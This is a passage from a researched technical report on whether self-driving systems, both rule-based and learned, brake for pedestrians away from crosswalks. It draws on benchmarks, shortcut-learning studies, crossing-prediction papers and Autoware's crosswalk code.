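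Nekrasov and colleagues adapted several methods from camera images to lidar for the test. The resulting models tended to classify the objects as familiar ones with high confidence. A lower warning threshold would catch more of the objects but also flag more of the ordinary scene.

Even a much better detector would raise many false alarms, because anomalies are rare. Suppose a scan contains 100,000 points, of which 50 are on the cart. With a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of only 1%, the software flags about 48 points on the cart and 1,000 elsewhere, so fewer than 5% of its warnings are correct. It can discard isolated flagged points and require that a warning persist over several scans, but it then warns later and misses some small objects.

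An anomaly detector would not find most jaywalkers either. The STU benchmark counts pedestrians as a familiar class wherever they are, and it excludes unusual behaviour. The cart might count as an anomaly, but the person pushing it would not. Anomaly detection can therefore back up an ordinary pedestrian detector but cannot replace it.

### One network from camera to path

An end-to-end model can go from camera images to a planned path without producing a grid, a name or an anomaly score. In the *WOD-E2E* benchmark (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), built from Waymo's recordings, a model can use images from eight cameras, the car's movement over the last few seconds, and an instruction to go straight, left or right. It outputs the car's position every quarter of a second for the next five seconds, as 20 pairs of coordinates.

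If the car keeps driving at 50 km/h, the positions are about 3.5 metres apart and the last is 69 metres ahead, well beyond the cart. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the positions get closer together and the last nine are at the same point, 19 metres ahead. This bunching may be the only sign that the model has responded to the person.

Many recent systems are vision-language-action models. Their developers take a model that can already answer questions about pictures and train it further to output a driving path. They hope that what it learned from the internet about shopping carts and the people who push them will carry over to driving.

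In *Poutine*, Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) started with a model that had 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They trained it on 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of rare situations from Waymo. A larger model had written explanations for many of the recordings. It was given the path the car later took, so it didn't have to predict it. Poutine learned to answer questions about relevant objects, explain what to do, choose a manoeuvre and output the path.

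The questions about objects covered a fixed list that included pedestrians, cyclists, animals and road hazards. Rowe and colleagues found in preliminary tests that yes-or-no questions produced much better labels than open-ended ones. The person with the cart would fit "pedestrian", and perhaps "road hazard" too. An object that fits nothing on the list can still affect the path because it appears in the image, but the model learns nothing about it from the written labels.

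For the Waymo scenes, Poutine takes only the current images from the three front cameras, which reduces computation. *DriveMA* (2026) describes a later model with the same restriction. Unlike the occupancy grid, neither model can compare two images to see how fast the cart is moving, so both have to infer its motion from clues such as the person's posture.

### Learning from recordings and from scores

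In imitation learning, the model outputs a path for a recorded scene, and training adjusts the model to bring that path closer to the one the car took. If the recorded driver stopped for the cart, the model learns to stop. One weakness, as *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) points out, is that the recording shows only one of several acceptable actions. A path that slows down early and passes safely behind the person differs from the recorded stop, so training penalises it, perhaps as heavily as a path that hits the person.

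Developers therefore often add reinforcement learning. Raters had scored three possible paths for each of 479 Waymo scenes. Rowe and colleagues had Poutine generate eight paths for a scene and scored each by comparing it with the rated ones. Training then made paths that scored above the average of the eight more likely and the rest less likely. For example, if two paths score 9 and six score 4, the average is 5.25, so the two become more likely and the six less likely.

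Training took 46 hours on four A100 processors, or 184 processor-hours. Writing the explanations took another 288 processor-hours. The total is modest for a research project, but it excludes training the models that Rowe and colleagues started from, which took far more computing.

Limited computing power also restricts what can run in the car. In *HERMES* (2026), a large model in the cloud describes the hazards in a scene, and a smaller one uses the description to plan the path. The experiments used descriptions prepared in advance. On the road, a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres for every second the cloud model takes to respond, so a description of the cart could easily come too late.

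### Tesla's case for replacing the code

In a post and a keynote in October 2025, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, explained the company's switch from hand-written driving code to a neural network. *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025) presents the keynote. According to *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, a blog that quotes the post, he argued that "codifying human values is incredibly difficult" and that learning them from data is easier. He also called the boundaries between perception, prediction and planning ill-defined.

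For example, a driver might cross the centre line to give the person with the cart more room. An engineer would have to set numbers for how much room is enough and how clear the other lane must be, for every combination of speed, visibility and traffic. Splitting the software into modules also causes a problem, because a perception module that reports "motorcycle, 88%" has discarded the details the planner would need to correct a mistake. In an end-to-end model, training on planning errors can also adjust the parts that process the image.

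Elluswamy conceded that modular systems may be easier to develop and debug at first. His arguments explain Tesla's choice of design, but they aren't evidence of how often its cars miss people. Tesla also had a commercial reason to make these arguments. Asterisk reports that Tesla's robotaxi pilot in Austin, launched in June 2025, used safety monitors, which is the clearest outside sign of how far the company trusted the system that year. The published tests of end-to-end driving discussed below used other developers' models, so they are evidence about the approach and not about Tesla's software.

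wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) contrasts this approach with one that needs countless engineers to write rules. Yet the published models bear out Brooks's point that learned systems still depend on human choices. Rowe and colleagues wrote the list of objects. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) describes a system that runs Alpamayo 1.5, a vision-language-action model from the chipmaker Nvidia, on Waymo's recordings. It uses hand-written conversions to adapt the images to the model's expected cameras and the resulting path to Waymo's vehicle.

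### How well do these models handle rare scenes?

Ordinary recordings contain little that would test a model on the person with the cart. In nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, driving straight and making regular turns account for about 90% of manoeuvres. To build WOD-E2E, Waymo searched its own driving logs for unusual situations. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of driving, automatic rules selected 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total. (The challenge page, Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, says 0.003%, which does not match these figures.)

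The dataset has 4,021 scenes of 20 seconds each, in 11 categories, and pedestrians are one of the largest categories. The selection rules for that category cover people who are hard to see because of obstructions or weather, behave unexpectedly, or do something unsafe around the driverless car. The rules do not mention crosswalks. But they depend on labels from Waymo's detection and tracking software, so they are less likely to select a person the software missed completely.

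Trained raters scored three possible paths at a critical moment in each scene. They started from 10 points and took off 2 for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They could deduct more for combined faults. If a model's path stays close enough to a rated path, it gets that path's score. Otherwise it gets a lower score, but never less than 4.

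| Path | Validation scenes | Hidden test scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine's starting model, without driving training | 5.59 | – |
| Poutine before reinforcement learning | 8.12 | 7.91 |
| Poutine after reinforcement learning | – | 7.99 |
| DriveMA | – | 8.08 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with adjusted guidance | – | 8.14 |
| Path the recording car took | 8.13 | – |

The starting model was far behind, so driving data clearly help. The explanations helped too, since Poutine's validation score before reinforcement learning fell from 8.12 to 7.94 without them. Poutine came first in Waymo's 2025 challenge, and *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* reported the best published test score in October 2026. These models at first appear to drive about as well as the cars that recorded the data, some of which were driving autonomously.

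A high score does not show that a path is safe, because the score tolerates dangerous differences. At 50 km/h, a path may be up to 4 metres ahead of or behind the rated one after three seconds, and 7.2 metres after five, without losing a point. If the best rated path stops 2 metres short of the cart, a path that stops 3.5 metres further on would hit the cart and still get full marks. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) found similar failures in real scenes. A path that did not yield to a cyclist and another that headed for the edge of the road both scored a perfect 10.

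The points also imply a questionable trade-off. Unnecessary braking loses at least 1 point, while the worst path loses no more than 6, because no score falls below 4. The earlier braking formula then gives a threshold of at least 1/(1 + 6), or about 14%, compared with 0.1% when a collision counted as 1,000 times as bad as a false stop. Poutine's reinforcement learning used this score as its reward. The model does not calculate such probabilities explicitly, but its training penalized dangerous paths much less than the harm from a real collision would warrant.

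Waymo defends the score with a simulation in which other road users react to the car. According to the supplement to the conference version, *WOD-E2E* (2026), the path with the best raters' score was also the best in the simulation in 82% of scenes, compared with 51% for the path closest on average to the recorded one.

The published results give little information about how well the models handle pedestrians, because the overall score is the average of the 11 categories and Xu and colleagues do not give separate pedestrian scores for the models they compare. If a model's pedestrian score fell by one point, its average would drop by only 0.09, which is less than the gap between Poutine and the best later result.

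The benchmark is also open-loop, so the model's path never changes what happens next. If a model brakes slightly late for the cart, the test doesn't place it closer to the cart a second later. Fail2Drive, a simulated test of rare cases such as animal crossings and blocked roads, does include these consequences. *BLUE* (2026) reports that its model succeeded in 59% of the unfamiliar scenarios, up from 55% for the model it was based on. The simulator's roads and animals may differ from real ones in ways that make the test harder or easier.

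Newer datasets use AI to choose scenes. For *nuReasoning* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro rates recordings from 1 to 10 by how rare or dangerous they are, and gives lower scores if a critical object does not influence the car's behaviour. This filters out unusual but harmless scenes. But if the recording car drove past the person with the cart without reacting, the scene might get a low score even though it would make a valuable test.

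### Do the models follow their own explanations?

A model that writes "a person is pushing a cart across the road, so I will slow down" seems easier to check than one that outputs only coordinates. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models' explanations match their driving, using a new dataset of 1,000 rare scenes, including road closures, accidents, night driving and bad weather. They extracted the steering and acceleration described in each explanation and compared them with the model's path.

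Depending on the model, the path left out at least one stated action in 50% to 97% of scenes. The small language model that interpreted the explanations may have caused some of this disagreement, but it averaged 95% accuracy in a test with reworded driving actions.

For eight of the ten models, the explanation was usually better than the path. Their driving scores improved when Wagner and colleagues used a simple model of how a car moves to convert the stated actions directly into a path. In the example, one of these eight models would write that the car should slow down for the cart and then output a path on which the car doesn't slow down.

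Alpamayo 2 had the best driving score, 5.06 out of 10, on a scale where 4 means a safe path that ignores the instruction and 7 means the right path at the wrong speed. UniAD, an older end-to-end model without written reasoning, scored 3.29. But only 14% of Alpamayo 2's explanations matched its path completely, and its paths were usually better than its explanations. Hiding the explanation from the part of the model that produces the path raised the score only from 5.06 to 5.10. Its engineers therefore could not rely on an explanation that mentioned the cart to learn why the car braked or to predict whether it would brake next time.

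## Do learned models pick up the crosswalk assumption on their own?

A model can learn to depend on crosswalks even if nobody wrote a rule about them, because doing so reduces its error on the training data. If engineers cannot learn from the model's explanation why it braked, they cannot tell whether it would have braked without a crosswalk in view.

Suppose a company trains a model to predict whether people standing at the kerb will cross. Its recordings show 500 people near a crosswalk, of whom 250 cross, and 500 people elsewhere, of whom 10 cross. Training adjusts the model to reduce its average error, often measured as cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what happened.

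```
26% for everyone                        average error ≈ 0.57
50% near a crosswalk, 2% elsewhere      average error ≈ 0.40
    part from people near a crosswalk                 ≈ 0.35
    part from people elsewhere                        ≈ 0.05
```

Using the crosswalk cuts the error by almost a third, so training pushes the model to use it. So far this is only a soft prior, and a sensible one. But perfect predictions of who crosses near a crosswalk would cut the error by another 0.35, while perfect predictions everywhere else would cut it by only 0.05. Learning how people move at crosswalks can therefore reduce the error seven times as much as learning how they move elsewhere. As a result, the model may learn to interpret posture and walking speed near crosswalks, but learn little more about the rest of the street than that people don't cross there.

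A learned model won't necessarily pick up the crosswalk assumption, because people step off a kerb in much the same way everywhere, and what the model learns at crosswalks may carry over elsewhere. Whether it does needs to be tested experimentally.

### Shortcuts and causal confusion

Researchers described this kind of failure well before applying it to crosswalks. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argue that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning, in which a model depends on a cue that predicted well in training but fails elsewhere. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) cites work from 2018 in which networks gave different predictions for the same object in different surroundings. It also warns that shortcuts are hard to remove when the collected data share a bias, such as similar backgrounds. This work concerns objects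 in general, so it gives a reason to test pedestrian detectors on people in unusual places but doesn't show that they fail.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example of a related problem. Suppose a model learns to drive from recordings that show both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model can match the recordings by braking when the light is on, but it then drives badly on the road, because the light comes on only after the car brakes. A model trained without the dashboard in view has to learn to brake for the pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives well.

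De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic video game that compared two driving models, only one of which received the car's past positions. The model with past positions predicted held-out recordings better, so a team that tested only on recordings would have chosen it. But when it drove, it had almost twice as many collisions as the other model (6.49 on average, compared with 3.38, with wide variation in both).

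Crosswalks differ from the dashboard light because they are a real reason to slow down. *CIVIL* (2025) gives a closer analogy. If a cup always stands next to a bowl while a robot learns to pick up the cup, the robot may learn to locate the cup by looking for the bowl. This works in every training example but fails when someone moves the bowl. A driving model could similarly use crosswalk stripes to decide which people to brake for.

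### A simulated car that drove faster near jaywalkers

In the simulation mentioned earlier, Aryan and colleagues seem to have observed a car that had learned the crosswalk assumption. The map was 120 metres square, with a four-way intersection, a T-junction and six crosswalks. Twelve pedestrians followed computed routes but learned when to go and when to wait. Each had a jaywalking tendency between 0 and 1, which the car could not observe. Whenever a pedestrian decided to go, the chance of jaywalking was a quarter of that tendency, or 12.5% on average. Aryan and colleagues trained the car and the pedestrians together, then tested them over 500 episodes of up to 50 seconds each.

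The car reached its destination in 78% of episodes and hit someone in 14%. Within 3 metres of a pedestrian, it averaged 5.43 metres per second near crosswalk users and 8.08 near jaywalkers, which is 97% of its top speed of 8.33. Jaywalking made up 13% of crossings but was associated with 62% of collisions, at least ten times as many per crossing as crosswalk use. The car began to brake an average of 3.38 seconds after a jaywalker first stepped into the road.

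Aryan and colleagues conclude that the car did not anticipate jaywalkers. It is tempting to go further and say that it had learned to expect people only at crosswalks, but another of their results counts against this. They changed how often pedestrians jaywalked and measured collisions again:

| Share of crossings that were jaywalking | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15% |
| 5% | 15% |
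| 13% | 16% |
| 30% | 18% |
| 50% | 28% |

If jaywalking had caused 62% of the collisions, removing it should have cut the rate from 16% to about 6%, or from 80 episodes to 30. It fell only to 15%, or 75 episodes. When everyone used crosswalks, other collisions apparently replaced most of those associated with jaywalking. (The usual rate in this test is 16% rather than 14%. The same car also had a 16% rate among pedestrians who never waited, so Aryan and colleagues may have used those pedestrians here, though they do not say so.)

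The speed gap may have other explanations. For example, cars slow down to turn at intersections, where crosswalks usually are, so the car might have been slower there even with nobody crossing. The paper does not give the average speed near empty crosswalks, which would help separate the two effects.

The car also didn't learn about crosswalks on its own, because its designers had built the distinction between crosswalk users and jaywalkers into its reward. It received 34 numbers describing its surroundings instead of camera images, so the experiment can't show whether a network would learn to depend on painted stripes.

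The study also does not show whether rules or learning work better. The best rule-based car drove towards its destination at full throttle, reaching it in 35% of episodes and hitting someone in 33%. Another version braked for pedestrians ahead but could not steer around them, and did no better. Neither resembles the pipelines that companies put on roads. Aryan and colleagues also tested everything on one synthetic map.

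### What do crossing predictors learn from real streets?

Some models predict from video whether a particular person will cross the road. Researchers usually train them on two datasets: JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving), which has 346 short clips, and PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation), which has six hours of driving footage. According to *TrajFusionNet* (2025), the PIE team filmed only in Toronto and in clear weather.

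The share of people who cross in a dataset depends heavily on whom the researchers include. Going by the counts in *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* (2022), 62% of the people in one part of JAAD cross the road, but the share drops to 19% when the researchers add everyone else visible in the clips. In PIE it is 28%. A model trained on one of these datasets learns that dataset's share as its starting estimate, whether or not it matches the streets where the model will run.

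Yao, Atkins and colleagues (2021) measured what crosswalk information adds to a model that predicts whether a pedestrian intends to cross, in *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction*. Their basic model used the person's position, an image of the person and the immediate surroundings, and a prediction of the person's next actions. They then added information about other objects, one type at a time. AUC, another name for AuROC, here compares the scores of people who intend to cross with those of people who do not. The last column is the difference between the two groups' average scores.

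| Added information (PIE) | AUC | Difference in average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Crosswalks | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| Traffic lights | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Bus and train stops | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| Nearby road users | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| All types, including signs and the car's own motion | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The model learned to use crosswalks without being programmed to treat them as important. With them, it separated the two groups better, although its accuracy at a fixed cut-off fell slightly, from 79% to 77%. The basic model may also have used crosswalks to some extent, since the image around each person can include stripes, so the comparison probably understates how much the model can gain from crosswalks.

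The same paper shows the drawback in one scene, where two people wait to cross a street without a crosswalk, traffic light or sign. The basic model gave one of them a crossing score of 0.80, but with all the extra information the score fell to 0.31. If the scores were probabilities, that drop would change the prediction from crossing to not crossing. When a scene contains no crosswalk, the model receives a row of zeros in its place, so it can learn to treat the absence as evidence.

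Yao and colleagues attribute the error to the missing crosswalk, light and sign together, and add that the model attended more to two cars than to the other person waiting. The example therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the missing crosswalk, but it shows that extra context can outweigh what a model had correctly inferred from the person.

Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction*, tested five models on PIE videos that the models had not seen in training, and singled out some dangerous situations. Everyone counted here did cross:

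| Situation | People | Share that each model caught |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-block, no zebra crossing, car at constant speed | 8 | 25–38% |
| Mid-block, close to the car | 6 | 17–50% |
| Car accelerating | 17 | 12–41% |
| Car has a green light | 28 | 21–46% |

The first row is weak evidence of a crosswalk assumption because it covers only eight people. The best models detected three of them, which is statistically compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 9% to 76%. The models also did badly in the other rows, including the one with a green light, where people were at an intersection, so something other than a missing crosswalk must be involved.

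The car's speed is one cue that learned models likely rely on. Most people who crossed in the PIE dataset did so when the car was stationary or slow, often presumably because its driver had already given way. Azarmi and colleagues trained a model on the car's speed alone, and it reached an AUC of 0.83. Such a model predicts the driver's behavior rather than the pedestrian's. When they shuffled each input to see how much the five models depended on it, speed mattered about four times as much as the pedestrian's posture.

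Once software drives the car, this cue becomes circular. If the software predicts no crossing, it doesn't slow the car, and it then treats the lack of slowing as evidence that no one will cross. Azarmi and colleagues propose replacing speed with the rate at which the distance to the person changes. But for someone standing still straight ahead, that rate is the car's speed, so the replacement may not remove the shortcut.

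It is hard to leave crosswalks out of a model's inputs entirely. *TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026) describes a model that receives a diagram of the scene with the person, other pedestrians, vehicles, the road and the sidewalk, but no crosswalk. But another part of the model receives the camera images and can learn from any crosswalk stripes in them.

### Tests of end-to-end models

Recent tests of end-to-end models are relevant to this question but don't answer it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained a model that plans a path from one front camera, the car's recent motion and a route instruction. They then used an AI image editor to change the camera image while keeping the other inputs the same. They added a pedestrian in 145 scenes, and these edits generally shortened the planned path or added braking.

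But another AI model chose the edits, and its instructions were to keep them realistic, for example by adding pedestrians only where a crosswalk was visible. The test therefore included the crosswalk assumption. The permitted edits included adding and removing pedestrians, stop signs and traffic lights, but not removing a crosswalk. Gagvani and colleagues also report a Waymo benchmark score for pedestrian scenes (7.98, compared with 7.77 overall), but they don't give separate scores for scenes with and without a crosswalk.

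In *SparseWAM*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted a pedestrian into 400 pictures of open road and removed the vehicle ahead from 400 others. They then measured how much these edits changed the numbers their model uses to represent a scene. The average change was 74% of the original size, compared with 52% when they changed the scene to night or rain. In DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, the weather and lighting edits had more than twice the effect of the edits to people and vehicles. Training for driving made the model more sensitive to objects that matter for driving. Yang and colleagues did not measure whether the car would brake for the inserted pedestrians.

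Researchers can test vision-language models more directly by asking them what would happen if the scene changed. For *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) wrote 7,285 such questions about real scenes. They call a pedestrian beside the road "dormant" if the person doesn't affect the car now but could within half a second, for instance by stepping off the kerb. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of all questions correctly, and four scored below chance. Models that answered better did not plan better paths. Chembu and colleagues described the changes in words rather than editing the images, so a model could answer correctly and still respond to crosswalk stripes when it drives.

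A limited search found no published test that removes the crosswalk from a scene and measures whether an end-to-end model still brakes for a pedestrian.

### The same street with and without its crosswalk

Such a test would need four versions of each scene, with and without the crosswalk and with and without the person. In this invented example, a car approaches at 50 km/h, and the table gives the speed each model plans for the point where the person is.

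| Scene | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk, empty road | 45 km/h | 45 km/h |
| Crosswalk, person in the lane | 0 | 0 |
| No crosswalk, empty road | 50 km/h | 50 km/h |
| No crosswalk, person in the lane | 0 | 50 km/h |

Both models slow a little for the crosswalk itself as a precaution, so the empty scenes are needed to measure how much the person changes the planned speed. Adding a person lowers model A's planned speed by 45 km/h at the crosswalk and 50 km/h elsewhere. It lowers model B's by 45 km/h at the crosswalk but not at all elsewhere, so model B brakes for people only when it detects stripes.

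If the editor has changed nothing else, a difference between the model's plans for the two scenes proves that the crosswalk influenced the plan. That influence is not necessarily a fault, because someone waiting at the kerb is more likely to cross at a crosswalk, and a good model may slow more for that person there. The difference should shrink as it becomes clearer that the person is crossing, and disappear once they are in the lane. Researchers would therefore need to repeat the test at several moments, from the kerb to the middle of the road.

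Image editors make mistakes that could ruin the comparison. In one of Gagvani and colleagues' examples, the editor added a stop sign but also deleted some parked cars. Removing the stripes could also leave a patch of unusually smooth asphalt that affects the model. Researchers can check for this by removing another marking of similar size, such as a turn arrow, and seeing whether the plan changes, since that edit should have little effect.

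The car's recorded motion can also make the test misleading. If the human driver had already begun to brake for the person, a model can continue braking without using the image. In Gagvani and colleagues' model, the route instruction and past motion alone accounted for about two thirds of the variation in its internal features. The test should therefore start from a moment before the driver reacted.

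A model that passes may still depend on context. When the stripes are missing, it could use the kerb ramps, signs and traffic lights that usually accompany a crosswalk.

### Can training remove the assumption?

Rebalancing the data is the simplest remedy. In the example at the start of this section, engineers could count each of the 10 crossings away from a crosswalk 25 times, and each of the 490 people who stayed on the kerb there about half. Half of the people in both places would then cross, so the crosswalk would no longer help the model predict who will cross. But the model would also give everyone at a kerb a 50% chance of crossing, and the car would slow for far too many people unless engineers corrected the probabilities afterwards. A large network could also memorise the ten people who crossed away from a crosswalk, because counting them 25 times adds no new examples.

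Yao and colleagues balanced their training batches, apparently between people who intended to cross and people who didn't, and their model still failed on the street without a crosswalk. Balancing the two groups overall doesn't remove the link between crossing and crosswalks. Landry and Akhloufi trained on JAAD and PIE together because many earlier models did much worse on the collection they had not been trained on. They report that their model generalises better than its predecessors, but more varied data reduces dependence on crosswalks only if it includes enough people crossing elsewhere.

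Engineers can also hide crosswalks during training. *GABRIL* (2025) describes a method called OREO, which finds objects in the training images and randomly blanks out some of them completely, so that the model can't depend on any single object. Blanking out crosswalks this way would force a driving model to use other evidence. *GABRIL* reports that adding recordings of where people looked improves OREO's results. But these recordings could make a model depend more on crosswalks, since careful drivers look at them.

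De Haan and colleagues propose experiments instead. Their method trains one network that can switch each possible cue on or off, then finds the right combination by asking an expert what to do in selected situations or by letting the model act and scoring the results. With 20 cues there are more than a million combinations, so the queries must be selected carefully. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that de Haan and colleagues demonstrated the method in simplified environments to which they had added the misleading cue themselves. Letting a model act on a real street to find out whether it ignores jaywalkers would be too dangerous, so this step would have to take place in simulation.

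Engineers can simulate as many mid-block crossings as they want, but the only measured result here is discouraging. Aryan and colleagues' car trained for 655 million simulated steps with jaywalkers on the road and a penalty for speeding near them, and it still drove faster near them than near crosswalk users. Training the pedestrians along with the car reduced collisions from 20% of episodes to 14%, partly because the pedestrians learned to wait for a fast-approaching car. Real pedestrians will not have had this training, which reduced collisions from 20% to 16% even when the trained pedestrians were paired with a car that had trained without them.

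Starting from a model with broad knowledge of the world might help, but training it on driving data can weaken that knowledge. Chembu and colleagues found that driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower on questions about cause and effect than the general-purpose models they were built on. None of these studies measures whether a remedy makes a car brake more reliably for people away from crosswalks.

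### Is a learned assumption worse than a written one?

A written crosswalk rule is much easier to find than a learned assumption, as the Tempe investigation showed. Engineers find a learned assumption only if they think to test for it. Yao and colleagues' model improved on every overall measure in their table when they added all the extra information, so those results did not reveal the street where it failed.

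The main advantage of a learned crosswalk assumption is that it is usually weaker than a hard-coded one. Unlike a system with a hard condition, a network normally still responds to a person in the middle of the lane when there is no crosswalk. In Yao and colleagues' example, the crossing score fell to 0.31 rather than zero, and further movement could have raised it again. But this response isn't guaranteed. A network can learn to give so little weight to people away from crosswalks that the car brakes too late, and the strength of the effect may vary from street to street in ways that no engineer chose.

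The written rule is also easier to fix than the learned assumption, though by less than one might expect. Deleting a line takes a minute, but other code may depend on it, and Uber changed its crossing goals only as part of a larger revision that took nine months. To weaken a learned assumption, engineers have to collect or create examples, retrain the network and check that it hasn't become worse at something else. The assumption can also return when the network is trained on new recordings, since most of the people in them will again be crossing at crosswalks. A company that relies on a learned model would therefore have to repeat the paired test after every retraining.

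## What are explicit crosswalk rules good for, and how are they combined with learned models?

A car that braked reliably for people everywhere could still behave wrongly at crosswalks. Suppose someone is walking towards a painted crossing on a two-lane street and is 4 metres short of the kerb. A car in the far lane is 50 metres from the crossing, travelling at 50 km/h. If neither changes speed, the car will pass about three seconds before the person reaches its lane, so software that only avoids collisions would not slow down.

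A considerate driver stops for people waiting to cross, and in some places the rules call for it. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers should give way to people waiting at a zebra crossing. Drivers in slow traffic should also keep a crossing clear when nobody is there, so that the next person can use it. Software can't infer these duties from positions and speeds alone, because they come from law and custom. Somebody has to write them down as rules, or a model has to learn them from drivers who follow them.

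### How Autoware decides who goes first

Autoware's crosswalk program puts the duty to yield into code. The program needs more from the map than the crossing's outline, so Autoware instructs map makers to link each crosswalk to the lanes it crosses, any stop lines in front of it and, where there are signals, the pedestrian lights.

The program then compares arrival times. In the example that Autoware uses to explain the comparison, the car may drive on if it will reach the meeting point more than 4 seconds before the person, or more than 13 seconds after. Otherwise it plans a stop. For the person 4 metres from the kerb:

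```
car reaches the meeting point       50 / 13.9           ≈ 3.6 s
person reaches it                   (4 + 5.25) / 1.4    ≈ 6.6 s
car's lead                          6.6 − 3.6           = 3.0 s, less than 4, so stop
```

The car stops even though it would have passed three seconds before the person reached its path. If the person were 6 metres from the kerb, the lead would be 4.4 seconds and the car would drive on. The calculation assumes the car holds its current speed, which Autoware lists as a known issue. A car already slowing for a junction will arrive later than calculated, so its real lead is shorter.

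Software that stops a car for pedestrians also needs a rule for when to drive on. People stand beside crosswalks to chat or wait for a bus, and a car that yielded until they left might never move. Autoware's program therefore drives on after waiting a set time for someone who shows no sign of walking. Engineers can also have it cancel a stop that would require braking harder than a set limit. They can have it ignore stationary pedestrians who suddenly appear in the data near a crosswalk with traffic lights, because the software sometimes mistakes a tree or a pole for a person.

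These rules are exemptions within a cautionary rule, and they are safe only if another program monitors the same people. For example, in the flowchart in Autoware's *Driving through a crosswalk*, the car stops once if someone is on the crosswalk, waits a few seconds, moves off when its path is clear and does not stop again for that crosswalk. If a second person steps out just after the car moves off, a different program would have to protect them.

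### Slowing down for an empty crosswalk

By default, the car doesn't slow down if it detects nobody near the crosswalk. A map maker can set a maximum speed for a particular crossing, which then applies even when the street is empty. With a 30 km/h limit at a crossing on a 50 km/h street, a car braking at 5 metres per second squared stops in 7 metres, compared with 19 metres from 50 km/h. If it slows and speeds up again gently, at 1.5 metres per second squared, it loses a little under two seconds.

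Slowing at every crosswalk would lengthen city trips, so a designer may prefer to slow only where something blocks the view. Autoware's optional setting for this sets the distance to check for hidden areas by multiplying the time until the car reaches the crosswalk by the assumed speed of a hidden person. At an assumed 1.4 metres per second, a car five seconds away checks within 7 metres of the point where its path meets the crosswalk. At two seconds it checks less than 3 metres, because anyone hidden further away could not reach that point before the car. A related option has the car stop level with vehicles parked just before the crosswalk, then continue after a set time.

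### What a red pedestrian signal switches off

At a crosswalk with lights, Autoware's program yields when the pedestrian signal is green or unknown, but not when it is red, which matches the right of way. When the signal is red, it also affects the prediction step, where "surrounding pedestrians are not predicted", according to *autoware_behavior_velocity_planner package from autoware_core repo*, a page covering version 1.10.0 (September 2026) in ROS Index, a directory of robotics software.

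The wording doesn't make clear whether the software drops every forecast for these people or only the extra path to the far side of the road. If it drops every forecast, someone who walks out against the signal gets less protection than someone who crosses 100 metres away, because the older predictor at least extended the second person's current motion in a straight line.

If the map marks a pedestrian light as one that the camera does not read, the software works out its colour from the lights for vehicles. Autoware infers that a pedestrian signal may be red when cars driving straight across that crosswalk have a green or amber light. This is a good way to guess the colour of a light, but it doesn't show whether somebody is in the road. The car's own green light can therefore cause the software to make no forecast for a person in front of the car.

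When the pedestrian signal is green, a different exemption applies, and the software makes no prediction for people who have stopped. A car turning at a junction often has a green light at the same time as the people crossing the street it is turning into. Someone at that kerb who looks up late from a phone and starts to cross has the right of way, but the software would not predict the crossing before their first step.

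Engineers could easily overlook all this in Autoware's planning simulator, where the pedestrian signal is unknown by default. The crosswalk program therefore yields at every crosswalk, and the simulated car is more cautious than a real one might be.

### What reacts to people elsewhere?

*Crosswalk design*, an older documentation page, describes a version of the program that responded only to people within two preset areas. Its developers chose this limit to guard against perception errors. In the current version, several other programs also react to people. The table shows the default settings for Autoware 2.0.0 listed in Autoware's *Planning component design*.

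| Program | Reacts to | Needs a mapped crosswalk | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | People on or heading for a crosswalk | Yes | On |
| Obstacle Stop | Objects on the car's path | No | On |
| Obstacle Slow Down | Objects near the path | No | On |
| Run Out | Objects moving towards the path | No | On |
| Occlusion Spot | Places where someone could be hidden | No | Off |
| Surround check | Objects close to a stopped car | No | Off |

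So someone crossing 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk has three programs to rely on, including Run Out, which is now on by default.

However, all three use the same list of detected objects. Run Out also uses predicted paths, so missing predictions near a red signal could weaken it too. Obstacle Stop reacts once the person is on the car's path, which in the kerb scene happens when the car is only 15 metres away.

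Autoware's emergency brake is a separate function in the control software that uses raw distance measurements rather than labelled objects. Autoware calls it the last safety layer, which must work even when perception or localisation fails. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 9 metres per second squared stops in 10.7 metres. With 15 metres available, the system has about 0.3 seconds to start braking.

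### A car that stopped for the bus and then drove on

A stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out is an even clearer reason for caution than a crosswalk. In Texas, drivers approaching one must stop and stay stopped, whether or not they can see a child. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo after one of its driverless taxis in Atlanta passed a bus whose stop arm was out. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA (2025) judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

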